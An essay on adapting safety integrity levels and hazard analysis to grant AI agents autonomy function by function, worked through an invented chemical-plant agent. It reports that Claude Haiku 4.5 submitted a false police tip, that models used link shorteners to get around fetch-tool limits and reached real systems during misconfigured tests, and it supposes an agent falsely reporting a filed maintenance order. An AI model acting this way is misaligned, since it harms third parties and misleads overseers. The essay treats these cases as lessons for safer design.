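# Allocating Autonomy to AI Agents Function by Function with Safety Integrity Levels

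## Functional safety, integrity levels and AI agents

Functional safety is the branch of engineering that deals with equipment meant to act when something dangerous happens, such as a signal that holds a train out of an occupied stretch of track. The International Electrotechnical Commission (IEC) publishes the field's main standard, IEC 61508. Its guide to the standard defines functional safety as the part of overall safety that depends on equipment "operating correctly in response to its inputs" (IEC, 2004). To decide how reliable such equipment must be, engineers split a system into functions, ask what harm would follow if each one failed, and give each a grade called a safety integrity level (SIL).

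AI agents are systems built on a learned model that plan and take actions through software tools to reach a goal. People who deploy them face a similar question about how much an agent may do before a person has to check. One answer is to borrow the engineers' method and grant autonomy one function at a time. Whether that works depends on how much of the method applies to any system rather than only to valves and sensors.

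### A trip on a reactor

One example is a reactor in which a liquid flows slowly through a feed line into a vessel holding another liquid. The two react and give off heat, which cooling water carries away. If the cooling fails while the feed keeps running, the contents get hotter, the reaction speeds up, and the vessel may eventually burst. In functional safety, a hazard is a potential source of harm, which here is the hot, reactive contents. The loss of cooling is the initiating event.

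In case the plant's ordinary control system can't cope, the owner fits a trip, which consists of a temperature sensor, a small dedicated computer that compares the reading with a limit, and a feed valve with a spring that pushes it shut. If the temperature passes the limit, the computer cuts the power that holds the valve open, the valve closes, and the reaction dies down without fresh feed. The closed valve is the safe state, and the safety function is to bring the plant to that state whenever the temperature passes the limit.

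Many things that make a reactor safer fall outside functional safety. In the IEC's example of an electric motor, a sensor in the windings that switches the motor off before it overheats counts as functional safety, but insulation that withstands the heat does not, even though both guard against the same hazard. A stronger reactor vessel would not count either.

The specification for the trip has to state what the trip does (shut the valve within a set number of seconds of the reactor reaching a set temperature) and how likely it must be to work when needed. That likelihood is called safety integrity. How much of it a function needs depends on how severe the harm could be and how often people are exposed to the hazard. In another of IEC's examples, lifting the hinged cover over a machine's rotating blade stops the blade. The integrity this function needs depends on whether the operator could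 lose a hand or only get a bruise if it fails, and whether the operator lifts the cover many times a day or less than once a month.

Lundteigen (2026), in *Functional Safety*, a textbook chapter from the Norwegian University of Science and Technology, works through the numbers for an overpressured tank, and they suit the reactor just as well. Suppose that without the trip the vessel would burst once in five years, and that the owner will tolerate one burst in 10,000 years. The required risk reduction is the ratio of the two frequencies:

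(1/5) ÷ (1/10,000) = 2,000

So the trip may fail at most once in every 2,000 times it is needed. The probability that a safety function fails when it is needed is called its probability of failure on demand (PFD), and here it must be no higher than 0.0005.

The trip does not have to meet this target alone. If a mechanical relief valve fails at most once in 20 times, the trip can fail up to once in 100, since 0.05 × 0.01 = 0.0005. This multiplication is valid only if a fault in one device does not affect the other. Lundteigen points out that it also leaves no margin for error in the estimates.

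Nobody can measure the tolerable frequency. Authorities, companies or society choose it, and choosing any figure at all means accepting some harm, however rarely.

### The four levels

IEC 61508 has four levels, each ten times as strict as the one below.

| SIL | Functions used rarely: probability of failure on demand | Functions used often or continuously: dangerous failures per hour |
|---|---|---|
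| 1 | 0.1 down to 0.01 | 10⁻⁵ down to 10⁻⁶ |
| 2 | 0.01 down to 0.001 | 10⁻⁶ down to 10⁻⁷ |
| 3 | 0.001 down to 0.0001 | 10⁻⁷ down to 10⁻⁸ |
| 4 | 0.0001 down to 0.00001 | 10⁻⁸ down to 10⁻⁹ |

The reactor trip needs SIL 3 because its target probability of failure on demand (PFD) is 0.0005. With the relief valve in place, the target PFD rises to 0.01, which is on the border between SIL 1 and SIL 2. Lundteigen takes the stricter level in such cases, so the trip would then need SIL 2.

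"Rarely" means less than one demand a year on average. The trip qualifies because it is idle most of the time. A controller that adjusts the feed all day has no separate "demands" to count, and a dangerous failure can lead to harm straight away, so engineers use a rate per hour. The two columns differ by a factor of 10,000, which is roughly the number of hours in a year. A rate of 10⁻⁵ per hour is about one dangerous failure in 11 years, and 10⁻⁹ is about one in 114,000 years. Much of what an AI agent does would fall in the right-hand column, since people use it far more than once a year.

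The standard does not apply to functions that need less than SIL 1. IEC's *Functional safety of electrical/electronic/programmable electronic safety-related systems* (2010), the current edition, also sets the lowest failure figures that can be claimed for a single system, at 10⁻⁵ on demand and 10⁻⁹ per hour. IEC's reason is that these figures represent what engineers can currently achieve with fairly complex systems. Some industries consider even SIL 4 unrealistic and leave it out, but railway signalling relies on it because it has few other systems to reduce the risk.

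### Why software has no failure rate

The reactor trip can fail in two ways. Random failures come from hardware wearing out or breaking, as when a spring corrodes or a sensor drifts out of calibration. Given enough identical valves and enough years, an engineer can count these failures and calculate a rate. Systematic failures result from mistakes people made in specifying or designing the system, such as setting the wrong temperature limit or choosing a valve too weak to close against the pressure in the line. Every copy has the same fault, which causes a failure whenever the right conditions arise.

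Lundteigen and Rausand, in *Concepts and Requirements*, tie the numbers in the SIL table to random hardware failures. These numbers are hard to apply to software, as the safety consultant Felix Redmill explained in 2000 in *Understanding the Use, Misuse and Abuse of Safety Integrity Levels*. Software does not wear out, so all its faults are systematic, and a method that adds up the random failure rates of components cannot produce a failure rate for it. Measuring the rate by testing is impractical too, because at the strict end of SIL 4 a tester would wait on average a billion hours for a single failure.

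IEC dealt with this by grading the effort that goes into keeping faults out. The standard has tables of techniques, several of which Lundteigen reproduces, with a recommendation for each SIL. Documenting each step of development is mandatory at every level, but the required thoroughness rises from low at SIL 1 and 2 to medium at SIL 3 and high at SIL 4. Static analysis, in which a tool checks source code for error-prone constructions without running it, has no recommendation at SIL 1 and 2 but is strongly recommended at SIL 3 and 4. Manufacturers base their own rules on these tables. For example, the automation company ABB lets customers write safety programs for one of its controllers in a text-based language up to SIL 3, though without loops, and in flow-chart form only up to SIL 2.

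The standard turns this effort into a probability by convention. IEC concedes in the introduction that the probability of systematic failure "cannot in general be quantified", but lets a supplier claim the numerical target if the work meets every requirement. In *What do we know about software reliability?*, a post to a mailing list for safety engineers, Ladkin (2020) wrote that IEC left out these probabilities deliberately and that the choice is controversial. The standard instead uses "systematic capability", a qualitative grade of how suitable a piece of hardware or software is for a function at a given SIL.

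Redmill argues that a good process does not necessarily produce the intended integrity level, and that if it did, nobody could prove it. A team that needed a SIL 2 system and followed the SIL 2 process therefore can't conclude that it has a SIL 2 system. Evidence that the team followed the process is a reason for more confidence, but it is usually not enough to show that the system meets its target. Redmill's objection seems right, and it separates two things that the same label can cover. Required integrity is the level needed given the risk, while achieved integrity is the level that the evidence supports. For software, deciding whether the achieved level meets the required one nearly always takes judgement.

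A learned model's failures are systematic, since its weights do not wear out. Its answers to the same request may vary from day to day, which can look random, but its tendency to answer badly comes from its data, training or instructions. The tables of techniques, however, assume a written specification and code that a reviewer can read, and Lundteigen interprets the 2010 edition as ruling out AI.

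Engineers built safety logic from electromechanical relays until the 1980s. When programmable controllers arrived, many engineers objected that software was hard to inspect, that its faults could stay hidden until a particular condition triggered them, that it was too easy to change, and that there were no mature methods for developing it. IEC did not publish the first edition of IEC 61508 until 1998, and safety software is now routine. This precedent is some encouragement for people who want to extend the method to AI. But the programs in those controllers were at least explicit, and a reviewer could check them line by line against the designer's requirements.

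### Cars and aircraft

Other industries have their own scales. The two most often mentioned alongside SIL are the automotive safety integrity level (ASIL) and the design assurance level (DAL) for aircraft.

| Scale | Where engineers use it | Levels, least to most demanding | What sets the level |
|---|---|---|---|
| SIL | Process plants, railways, machinery | 1, 2, 3, 4 | The risk reduction that the function has to supply |
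| ASIL | Road vehicles | A, B, C, D (with "QM" below A, for items that need only ordinary quality management) | Severity of injury, exposure to the situation, and how well a driver could avoid the harm |
| DAL | Civil aircraft | E, D, C, B, A | How severe the effect would be if the function failed |

ASILs cannot be converted exactly to SILs, because the two scales measure different things. A SIL has a numerical target, while an ASIL is a qualitative judgement on three questions, and its standard, ISO 26262, contains no conversion to SIL. Comparison charts often place ASIL D next to SIL 3, which does little harm as a rough guide. The highest ASIL covers the hazards of a full passenger van, while the highest level on the aircraft scale, DAL A, covers those of an airliner loaded with fuel and people. Published comparisons put ASIL D level with DAL B, level with DAL A, or somewhere between.

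Even the meaning of "SIL" depends on the standard. Redmill compared three standards that used the idea and found that each derived the levels differently. The IEC standard started from the risk reduction needed, a British motor-industry guideline started from how far the people in a vehicle could still control it after a failure, and a UK defence standard combined severity with probability. They also had different rules for building a high level out of lower ones. Because of these differences, a level means little without the name of the standard used.

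### A level belongs to a function

Lundteigen insists that a SIL belongs to a specific safety function, not to the system that carries it out, and Redmill calls it misleading and dangerous for suppliers to advertise "a SIL 3 pump". On the reactor, SIL 3 describes the whole chain from sensor through computer to valve, including any critical action a person has to take along the way.

A SIL certificate on a product means, roughly, that the device is fit for use in a function at that level, provided someone chooses and installs it properly. A reliable level sensor protects nobody if an installer mounts it where it cannot measure the true level. The suitability of software also depends on how it is used. Omron's *What Does Software Safety Integrity Mean*, an automation supplier's help page that reproduces text from IEC, treats "SIL 2 software" as shorthand for software developed with techniques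 good enough for one particular SIL 2 function. Moving it to another SIL 2 function is risky because a seemingly trivial difference in use can have large consequences.

It follows that there can be no such thing as a SIL 2 language model. The same model might draft a shift report, where a mistake costs somebody ten minutes, and propose a new temperature limit for a reactor, where a mistake could cost lives. Those are two functions with two required levels. (The "AI safety levels" of some AI developers grade whole models and are a different idea.)

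One rule in the standard makes it harder to assign levels function by function. If a single system carries out several safety functions with different levels, IEC applies the requirements of the highest level to the entire system, unless the functions' implementations are sufficiently independent. Designers can often show that independence on a plant with separate sensors and computers. But if every function of an agent runs through one model, the rule could subject the shift report to the same level as the temperature limit.

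### AI agents and the proposal

Definitions of an AI agent vary but overlap considerably. *ASTELD* (2026) describes a software system in which a large language model keeps a persistent state, plans several steps toward a user's goal, calls external tools to carry them out, and can act without a person approving each step. A chatbot that only answers questions does not qualify. The model supplies the general ability, and ordinary software around it, which engineers call scaffolding, connects it to tools such as a web browser or, at a chemical plant, the system that sets the feed rate.

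Autonomy is how far such a system may act without a person deciding, approving or watching. *Risks and Controls for Multi-Agent Systems* (2026) describes a range from agents that pause often for approval to agents that decide and execute by themselves. According to *Defining AI Agents* (2026), most agents are not fully autonomous. However, *ASTELD* places the agent software OpenClaw as high as the fourth of five levels, where an agent breaks down a complex goal and carries it out from end to end.

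The proposal is possible because autonomy is partly a design choice. *Levels of Autonomy for AI Agents* (2025) shows this with an example agent that the developer moves through five levels of autonomy by changing the user's role, while the agent's model, tools and computer and the user's request stay the same. Setting the level separately for each of the agent's functions would be a small extension of this approach.

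The nearest existing scheme, in *Generative AI in Systems Engineering* (2026), rates applications of language models by their autonomy, on four levels from assisted to fully automated, and by their impact on engineering outcomes. Applications with more autonomy need more rigorous assurance. The proposal under test applies the same principle to individual functions, with integrity levels as the measure. For each function, engineers determine the integrity that the risk requires and gather evidence of the integrity that the function achieves. The agent may act alone where the evidence shows that the function achieves the required integrity. Otherwise, a person approves the action, or conventional equipment limits what the agent can do.

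Three assumptions hold this up:

1. Engineers can list the agent's functions.
2. They can make the parts independent where the argument needs independence.
3. The whole does nothing that the parts do not.

A reactor trip easily satisfies these conditions. Its function can be stated in one sentence, it can have its own sensor and valve, and it can only close the valve. Even so, Redmill wants "a very strong argument" that a plant and its protection system fail independently before anyone multiplies their failure probabilities.

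With an agent, all three need to be justified. The language model inside is general-purpose, and *Risk Analysis Techniques for Governed LLM-based Multi-Agent Systems* (2025) notes that one agent framework can serve very different applications with a change of tools. The model has no natural list of functions, so the list has to come from the tools and permissions that people give the agent. Independence is doubtful for any two functions that share a model. An agent also makes plans, combining functions in sequences that nobody specified in advance, and these combinations could produce behaviour that no test of a single function would reveal.

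There is little theory to draw on here. *A Three-Layer Probabilistic Assume-Guarantee Architecture Is Structurally Required* (2026) argues that the field is producing safety mechanisms for language-model agents faster than ways to combine and certify them, and that companies are already deploying such agents in safety-critical settings. It is a position paper promoting its own architecture, so its claims call for some caution. But the problem it describes is specific and central to a function-by-function method, because an engineer could have sound evidence for every function and still have no accepted way to combine it into a safety case for the whole agent.

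## Splitting an agent into functions

Integrity levels are assigned to functions, so the first step is to list the agent's functions. Civil aviation has a well-tried procedure for this kind of work, called functional hazard assessment.

Engineers carry out the assessment before they choose the hardware or software. They list each function the aircraft must perform, ask how it could fail, describe the effect on the aircraft and the people in it, and rate the severity of that effect. Four prompts cover most of the ways a function can fail: it is absent when needed, it is wrong, it is late, or it happens unrequested.

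ARP4761, the industry guideline for these assessments, uses slowing an aircraft on the ground as a worked example. If the brakes don't work on landing and the crew had no warning, the aircraft runs off the end of the runway at speed, which the guideline rates as catastrophic. If the crew know beforehand, they can choose a more suitable airport and have emergency services waiting, so the rating drops by one grade. The guideline also rates brakes that come on by themselves late in the take-off run as catastrophic.

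None of this requires knowing what is inside the brakes. This is useful for learned models, whose inner workings are hard to inspect, because an engineer can work out what a wrong temperature would do to a reactor without knowing why a model might set it.

### The plant agent

An invented but plausible agent will serve as the example from here on. It works at a plant that makes chemicals in batches, one vessel-load at a time, in reactors like the one with the trip. Operators type requests to it, and it also works through the night on standing instructions. A single language model does all the work, through tools that connect it to the plant's computers. The agent has four functions:

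1. It answers questions from plant data, such as temperature records and batch logs.
2. It files maintenance orders, which can take equipment out of service.
3. It changes reactor temperature set-points. A set-point is the temperature that the ordinary control system tries to hold.
4. It suspends alarms, so that an alarm that keeps sounding for no good reason stays quiet for a while.

The agent cannot open or close a valve directly, and it has no connection to the trip.

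### Listing effects rather than skills

Dividing the agent into skills instead, such as reading documents, reasoning, arithmetic and writing code, would not help the engineer decide where it may act alone. Developers test models on skills like these, so there would be plenty of evidence for each, but the harm from a failure depends on which function is using the skill. If the plant agent reasons badly, the result could be a clumsy sentence in a shift report or a reactor running 40 degrees too hot, and the engineer has to assume the worst. Since all four functions use reasoning, and most of them use the other skills too, nearly every skill would end up with the most demanding level.

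An owner can't take away a skill, either. An administrator can quickly revoke the agent's permission to write set-points, but nobody can remove its ability to reason about reactors without also affecting its ability to reason about pumps.

Commands, permissions and tools make better entries because the agent affects the world through them. *Trustworthy Agentic AI* (2026), a survey of how agents fail, describes how a hallucination (a statement the model has made up) can lead to an incorrect tool call and then affect later steps. The harm a hallucination does depends largely on the tool. *Safe, as They See It* (Brinsa, 2026), a consultant's commentary on certifying AI, compares an assistant that drafts an email for review with an agent that can send it. Both have the same writing skill, but the agent can send an embarrassing email before anyone has reviewed it.

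Older lists of functions often mix actions and skills. *Considerations in Assuring Safety of Increasingly Autonomous Systems*, a report for NASA by Alves, Bhatt and colleagues (2018), sorts the requirements for an automated co-pilot into eleven groups. "Communicate with ATC" (air traffic control) and "Ground Maneuvering" are actions an aircraft's crew takes on the outside world. "Calculations" is closer to a skill, and its hazard depends on whether the result is used for a landing distance or an estimated arrival time. Such a group helps organise requirements, but an engineer would have to trace each calculation to the action that uses it before rating it.

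### Actions and stages

*A Model for Types and Levels of Human Interaction with Automation* (Parasuraman, Sheridan and Wickens, 2000) divides automated work another way, into four stages: acquiring information, analysing it, deciding what to do, and acting. A designer can automate each stage to a different degree. A weather radar, for instance, automates only the first stage, and the pilot does the rest.

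McDermid, Calinescu and colleagues (2024), in *The Safety of Autonomy*, use a similar model with the stages sense, understand, decide and act. They examine understanding and deciding separately. For understanding, they look for errors in the system's picture of the world that could lead to a hazardous decision. For deciding, they assume the picture is perfect and look for decisions that would still be undesirable.

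A set-point change can go wrong because the agent has bad data or because it makes a bad decision. If a temperature sensor stuck at 60 °C two hours ago, a sensible decision based on that reading can overheat the batch. The agent could also have correct readings but raise the temperature too far because it is trying to finish the batch before the shift ends. Comparing the reading with another sensor would catch the stuck sensor but would not prevent the second error.

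Stages work less well as the list of functions. Harm to the reactor begins only when the new set-point reaches the control system. Before that, one model has read the data, analysed it and made the decision, possibly in a single stretch of text, so there may be no clear boundary for counting failures of "analysis". An action, by contrast, passes through a tool as a command with a time and a value, which ordinary software can record or block.

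The stages help show where a person can step in. Abbass (2019), in *Social Integration of Artificial Intelligence*, gives the example of bank loan software. It might recommend a loan to someone who can reject it, or it might assess the borrower, decide the amount and issue the loan on its own authority. Abbass counts software as autonomous only if it has that authority. When software supplies only an analysis, Abbass leaves whoever acts on it to manage the risk.

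The plant agent's first function is of that kind, because the agent stops after analysis and the operator decides and acts. But the operator can manage the risk only with another source of information about the reactor. An operator who knows the cooling flow only from the agent's answer cannot catch an error in it. So "answers questions" belongs on the list of functions, even though the agent changes nothing when it answers.

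A practical hazard table has one action per row, and the analyst goes through the stages for each action to look for causes.

### A precedent from cars

The car industry already grades automation by function. SAE J3016, the standard that defines six levels of driving automation from 0 to 5, applies them to driving features rather than whole cars. One car might have a motorway feature at level 2, which steers and controls the speed while the driver watches the road, and a parking feature at level 4, which needs no driver to take over as long as it stays within its limits. The level at any moment is that of the feature in use, though people often talk about "a level 3 car". Each feature also has an operational design domain, meaning the roads, speeds, weather and other conditions that its makers designed it for.

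This is a good precedent for giving one agent several levels of autonomy. However, a driver usually chooses which feature to switch on, whereas an agent chooses among its own functions and may use three of them within a minute.

### A hazard table for the plant agent

The table applies the four prompts to each function. It leaves out the trip, the relief valve and anyone who might notice the problem in time, because engineers account for those later, when they calculate the risk.

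| Function | Absent | Wrong | Late | Unrequested |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Answers questions from plant data | The operator looks the figure up by hand | The operator believes that the cooling is normal and does nothing | The answer describes conditions that have already changed | A message distracts the operator during an emergency |
| Files maintenance orders | A worn cooling pump stays in use and fails | A crew shuts down the wrong pump, and a running reactor loses cooling | The pump fails before the repair | A working pump or sensor goes out of service in the middle of a batch |
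| Changes temperature set-points | The reactor stays hot when the recipe calls for cooling | Too high: the reaction runs away. Too low: unreacted feed builds up | Cooling starts after the reaction has sped up | The temperature changes during a step that needed it steady |
| Suspends alarms | False alarms go on and bury a real one | The real alarm goes quiet and the false one keeps sounding | Operators work through a flood of alarms in the first minutes of an emergency | Nobody hears that the reactor is overheating |

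Filling in such a table requires people who know the plant. A software engineer who thinks of heat as the danger could easily miss the risk of a temperature set-point that is too low. The reaction slows while the feed keeps flowing, so unreacted material collects in the vessel and may react all at once when the temperature rises again.

If the agent fails to perform an alarm function, the result is mostly a nuisance, but performing one unrequested could hide the start of a disaster. A designer can therefore make the alarm system refuse every request it cannot check, so that a dangerous failure by the agent becomes a missing action, which the plant can usually tolerate. Refusal is a worse fallback for set-points, because some batches need cooling on time.

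The aviation example also distinguished failures the crew know about from silent ones. An agent can fail silently in an unusual way, by reporting that it filed a maintenance order when it did not. The operators would then stop worrying about the worn pump, which is worse than if the agent had no maintenance function at all. They should therefore get confirmation from the maintenance system, not the agent.

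The action in a given row of the table can be harmless or dangerous depending on what the plant is doing. Suspending the temperature alarm on an empty vessel, for example, hurts nobody. McDermid and colleagues think the only realistic way to identify hazards in complex environments is scenario by scenario, and they warn that it is hard to know whether the scenarios are sufficient. At the plant, this means going through the table again for filling, reaction, cooling and cleaning.

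To rate the severity of each cell, *Trustworthy Agentic AI* suggests four criteria:

- how widely the harm could spread
- whether anyone could reverse it
- whether anyone could detect the failure before the harm occurred
- how autonomous the agent was at the point of failure

The survey's ratings are illustrative judgements that its authors have not validated against real incidents. The plant's table should omit the survey's last criterion. The owner is using the table to choose the agent's autonomy, so a rating that already assumed a degree of autonomy would make the argument circular.

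The four prompts come from machines much simpler than agents, so it helps to compare them with the 14 failure modes in *AgentDoG 1.5* (2026), a framework for judging whether an agent has behaved safely. Several match the prompts. "Unconfirmed or Over-privileged Action" is a kind of unrequested action, incorrect tool parameters produce a wrong action, and inaction is a missing action. Others, such as flawed planning, are causes that would help explain a cell in the table. None of the 14 is explicitly about lateness, which can decide the outcome on a reactor. But the list includes unauthorised disclosure, which the plant's table lacks. An agent that answers questions from plant data could give a secret recipe to someone with no right to see it, and an owner who cares about that should add disclosure to the table.

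A language model might help an engineer with the first draft of the table, but the plant's own people should decide the ratings. *SAFARI* (Wu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) tested nine language models on a benchmark of 3,000 industrial cases from the car industry's version of this exercise. The models often wrote plausible descriptions of hazards but left out important details of the situation. They were poor at assigning ASILs, largely because they misjudged how well a driver could control the outcome. The best score was 0.261, where 1 is perfect and every level counts equally.

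### Tools that allow almost anything

The plant agent's list is short because each of its tools does one thing. Many other agents have a web browser or a shell, a program that runs whatever command the agent types. Through a shell, an agent can delete files, install software, or write a program that does something nobody has thought of. In a browser, every form on every website could be a separate function. "Uses a browser" can go on a list of tools, but it covers too many actions for anyone to say what would happen if the agent made a mistake.

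In a case from July 2026, Anthropic had its model Claude Haiku 4.5 invent and carry out example tasks on randomly selected web pages. One page was about an unsolved homicide and had a tip form run by the Philadelphia police. The model wrote that it might have information and had seen someone "matching the description" in the area, although the website contained no description, and then submitted the form.

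Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) groups the case under submitting a sensitive form on a real website. The model's instructions prohibited logging in, creating accounts, entering personal data, buying anything, or submitting anything destructive. Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Says Its Claude Model Sent Philadelphia Police a False Homicide Tip* (2026) quotes the company's explanation that "the instructions did not rule out form submissions."

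That explanation is a little too simple, because a false tip about a murder is arguably destructive and one of the prohibitions might have covered it. But the instruction left the model to judge what "destructive" meant. If someone had listed "submits forms to strangers" as a function and asked what a wrong submission could do, they would fairly easily have thought of a false report to the police.

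The tip did no known damage, because the police website marked it as spam and never forwarded it. According to Fortune's *After Anthropic's Claude AI submits a false tip* (2026), the police did not learn of it until Anthropic notified them in October, almost twelve weeks later. *Anthropic says Claude sent a fake murder tip to police* (Stan, 2026) mentions that Anthropic's agents also filed 20 incomplete visa applications with the US State Department, which processed none of them.

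Tools that look narrow can have the same problem. Anthropic also found models using link-shortening services to get around limits in a tool for fetching web pages. A web address can carry an instruction to the server that receives it, so an agent that can fetch any address may be able to change things as well as read them.

A list can also be wrong because the agent has access that nobody meant to give it. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) covers four incidents in which models broke into real organisations' systems during security tests. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a misconfiguration had connected the models to the open internet. Since design documents may be wrong, engineers should base the list on what the agent's accounts and network connections actually let it do, and test that access.

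### Allow-lists and prohibitions

Claude Haiku 4.5 had a list of prohibitions, so it could do anything the list did not cover. With an allow-list, people write down the permitted actions and software blocks the rest. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) makes the standard case for this approach. People will leave things off either kind of list, but omissions from an allow-list are easier to notice, because a legitimate action fails, a user complains, and somebody fixes it. When a prohibition is missing, the action goes through and may go unnoticed, as the false tip did for weeks.

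Another advantage of allow-lists in a function-by-function method is that the list of functions is also the list of permissions, so the agent cannot take an action that nobody has assessed.

This only works if the entries in the allow-list are narrow. The entry "submits web forms" would have let the false tip through. A list of permitted shell commands can fail in the same way, because some ordinary commands can start any other program. A useful entry for the plant agent would specify the equipment, the range of values and the rate of change, for example "changes the set-point of reactor 1, between 40 and 70 °C, by at most 2 degrees in ten minutes". Software outside the model then has to enforce these limits.

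The main objection to allow-lists is that they make a general agent much less useful, since people want it to handle requests that nobody foresaw. Brinsa reports that Anthropic thought defining the scope more clearly might have prevented some of its incidents, but Anthropic also conceded that Claude meets ambiguous and impossible tasks every day. One compromise is to keep the open-ended tool and limit what it can reach. For example, an agent could have a shell on a disposable computer with no network connection and only copies of the data. Nobody could list everything the agent might do there, but if the isolation works, the worst outcome is a ruined copy. Anthropic's misconfigured tests are a reason to check the isolation.

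Prohibitions are still useful for limiting permitted actions. The plant could let the agent suspend alarms in general but have the alarm system reject any request to suspend a high-temperature alarm on a running reactor.

Even a complete allow-list leaves a large share of the risk. *ForesightSafety-SAGE* (2026) tested agents built on 12 models and measured how often its scenarios brought out unsafe behaviour. The rate was 71.5% for instability over long tasks and 67.7% for drifting from the objective. It was lower for risks with clear boundaries, such as making unauthorised decisions or gaining extra privileges, which are the risks an allow-list controls best. An agent that drifts from its objective while running a plant overnight could do so using only permitted set-point changes.

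## Setting the integrity each function requires

The hazard table shows that too high a set-point could lead to a runaway reaction, but not how reliable the agent, or the equipment behind it, has to be. Engineers have several methods for determining the safety integrity level a hazard requires. They differ in how much arithmetic they involve and in whether the analyst has to know how often the function fails, which is the hardest figure to obtain for an AI agent.

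### The risk graph

A risk graph is a decision tree that fits on one page. The analyst takes one hazard and answers four questions, and each answer leads down a branch:

- How bad would the harm be, from a minor injury to several deaths?
- How much of the time is somebody in the danger area?
- Could they get out of the way?
- How often would the accident happen without the safety function?

Most branches end in a SIL. Those for the mildest risks end in a note that ordinary good engineering is enough, and those for the worst risks end in a warning that one safety function is not enough.

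In the runaway reaction, a burst vessel could kill someone, a person is beside the reactor about 8% of the time, and nobody could escape the burst. A burst would also be very rare even without the trip, since an operator or the relief valve would usually prevent it. Suppose these answers lead to SIL 1. Charts often split the second question at 10% of the time, so an analyst who estimated 12% would take the other branch and arrive at SIL 2. Each branch represents a factor of about ten, so the chart's result doesn't show that the two analysts' estimates were close.

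Somebody also has to calibrate the chart, adjusting it until its results match the risk the owner will accept. IEC (2016) includes an example calibration in part 3 of IEC 61511, the version of IEC 61508 for the process industries. If a plant's team copies another company's chart, it also adopts that company's view of tolerable risk. With a suitable chart, though, a team can quickly screen a long list of functions and pick out the few that need a proper calculation.

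### Severity, exposure and controllability

Car engineers assign an ASIL by scoring severity, exposure and controllability. Severity runs from 1 (light or moderate injuries) to 3 (injuries people may not survive). Exposure runs from 1 to 4, where 4 means the car spends more than a tenth of its operating time in the relevant situation. Controllability runs from 1 (at least 99% of drivers would avoid the harm) to 3 (fewer than 90% would).

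ISO 26262 has a table that turns the three scores into a level, and adding the scores gives the same result. A total of 10 is ASIL D, 9 is C, 8 is B and 7 is A, and anything lower needs only ordinary quality management. Steering that locks at motorway speed scores 3, 4 and 3, so it is ASIL D. If it could lock only at walking pace, it might score 1, 4 and 2, which is ASIL A.

The scale is for road vehicles, but the same reasoning applies to the reactor. A burst scores 3 for severity. If the reactor spends a third of the day in the reaction step, exposure scores 4. Controllability depends on who is around. An operator at the screen, with an alarm and plenty of time, might justify a 2, for a total of 9. At night, when the agent is working through its standing instructions and the only operator is at the other end of the site, controllability scores 3 and the total is 10, so the same action needs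 a higher integrity level.

None of the three scores depends on how often the function fails. The analyst assumes it has failed and works out what happens next. This is an advantage with a learned model, because an engineer can judge the effects of a bad set-point without knowing how often the model will produce one. But the result is only a grade, so the owner can't use it to determine how much a relief valve helps or whether a second one would be worth the money.

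### Layer of protection analysis

Layer of protection analysis (LOPA) answers that kind of question with a multiplication. A protection layer is one independent barrier between an initiating event and the harm, such as a relief valve, or an alarm together with the operator who responds to it. *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* (2023), which applies the method to people and AI working together in process plants, has the formula. In words, it is:

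frequency of harm = frequency of initiating event × PFD of layer 1 × PFD of layer 2 × …

Each calculation covers one cause and one consequence. Here the cause is the agent setting a dangerously high temperature during a reaction, and the consequence is a burst vessel. All the figures are assumed.

| Event | Assumed figure | Frequency so far, per year |
|---|---|---|
| The agent writes a dangerous set-point | 0.2 a year | 0.2 |
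| The operator misses the high-temperature alarm | 1 time in 10 | 0.02 |
| The relief valve fails | 1 time in 100 | 0.0002 |

Without a trip, the vessel would burst 2 × 10⁻⁴ times a year, or once in 5,000 years. The owner will tolerate 10⁻⁵ a year, or once in 100,000 years. The trip has to make up the difference:

10⁻⁵ ÷ (2 × 10⁻⁴) = 0.05

So the trip may fail once in every 20 times that the plant needs it, which is SIL 1.

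The operator's figure has some support, since *The Digital Divide in Process Safety* lists 0.1 as a typical failure probability for an operator responding to an alarm. That figure applies only if the alarm leaves enough time to act. An operator who needs ten minutes to find the cause can't stop a reaction that runs away in three. A person who approved each set-point in advance might count as another layer of protection, if they had the time and information to catch a bad one. The agent's figure of 0.2 has no such support, so someone at the plant would have to measure it or guess.

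When the initiating event was a cooling failure, the same trip needed SIL 2 or SIL 3 because the other protection layers were fewer or weaker. A trip that guards against several causes has to meet the strictest requirement any of them sets. If the owner means the tolerable frequency of 10⁻⁵ a year to cover every way the vessel could burst, it also has to be divided among the causes. Split equally among five causes, it allows each 2 × 10⁻⁶ a year, and the trip's target for bad set-points falls from 0.05 to 0.01, on the border of SIL 2. Analysts who work through one scenario at a time can easily forget to make this division.

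### What the agent itself has to achieve

The SIL 1 in this calculation applies to the trip. To find what the owner requires of the agent, the analyst reverses the formula and divides the tolerable frequency by the failure probabilities of whatever layers are present. Dividing the result by 8,760, the number of hours in a year, gives an hourly rate to compare with the right-hand column of the SIL table.

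| Protection behind the agent | Dangerous set-points allowed | Rate per hour | Level the agent needs |
|---|---|---|---|
| Operator, relief valve and SIL 1 trip | One in 5 years | 2.3 × 10⁻⁵ | Below SIL 1 |
| Operator and relief valve | One in 100 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁶ | SIL 1 |
| None | One in 100,000 years | 1.1 × 10⁻⁹ | SIL 4 |

An agent that could burst the vessel without any other layer failing would need to be about as dependable as railway signalling. With three layers behind it, the requirement falls below the lowest safety integrity level. The main reason to expect the method to be of some use for AI agents is that the owner can rely mostly on equipment that engineers already know how to assess.

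Even when a function is rated "below SIL 1", the owner still has to show that dangerous failures are rare. If the agent changes a set-point 20 times a day, one dangerous change in five years is one in 36,500 changes.

The calculation doesn't cover set-points that are too low, which let unreacted feed build up. When that feed finally reacts, the trip would close the feed valve as designed, but the feed would already be in the reactor. That row of the hazard table needs its own LOPA and a different safety function, such as one that stops the feed whenever the reactor is too cold to use it up. Suspending alarms fits the format even less well, because it doesn't start an accident but weakens the operator's layer of protection in every calculation that relies on an alarm.

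### How much credit an agent deserves

A LOPA team can make almost any design look safe by using low enough failure estimates. IEC 61511 therefore limits how reliable a team may claim a plant's ordinary control system is, since that system, which adjusts temperatures and flows, isn't built to the safety standard.

When the ordinary control system is a possible cause of the problem, the calculation must assume at least 10⁻⁵ dangerous failures per hour, or about one every 11 years. When it is a protection layer, it can reduce risk by a factor of at most 10, so its PFD can be no lower than 0.1. Kenexis, a consultancy whose podcast covers the standard clause by clause, also discusses a limit of two items per scenario, counting both causes and protection layers. The control system can therefore supply two layers if something else caused the problem, but only one if it was the cause.

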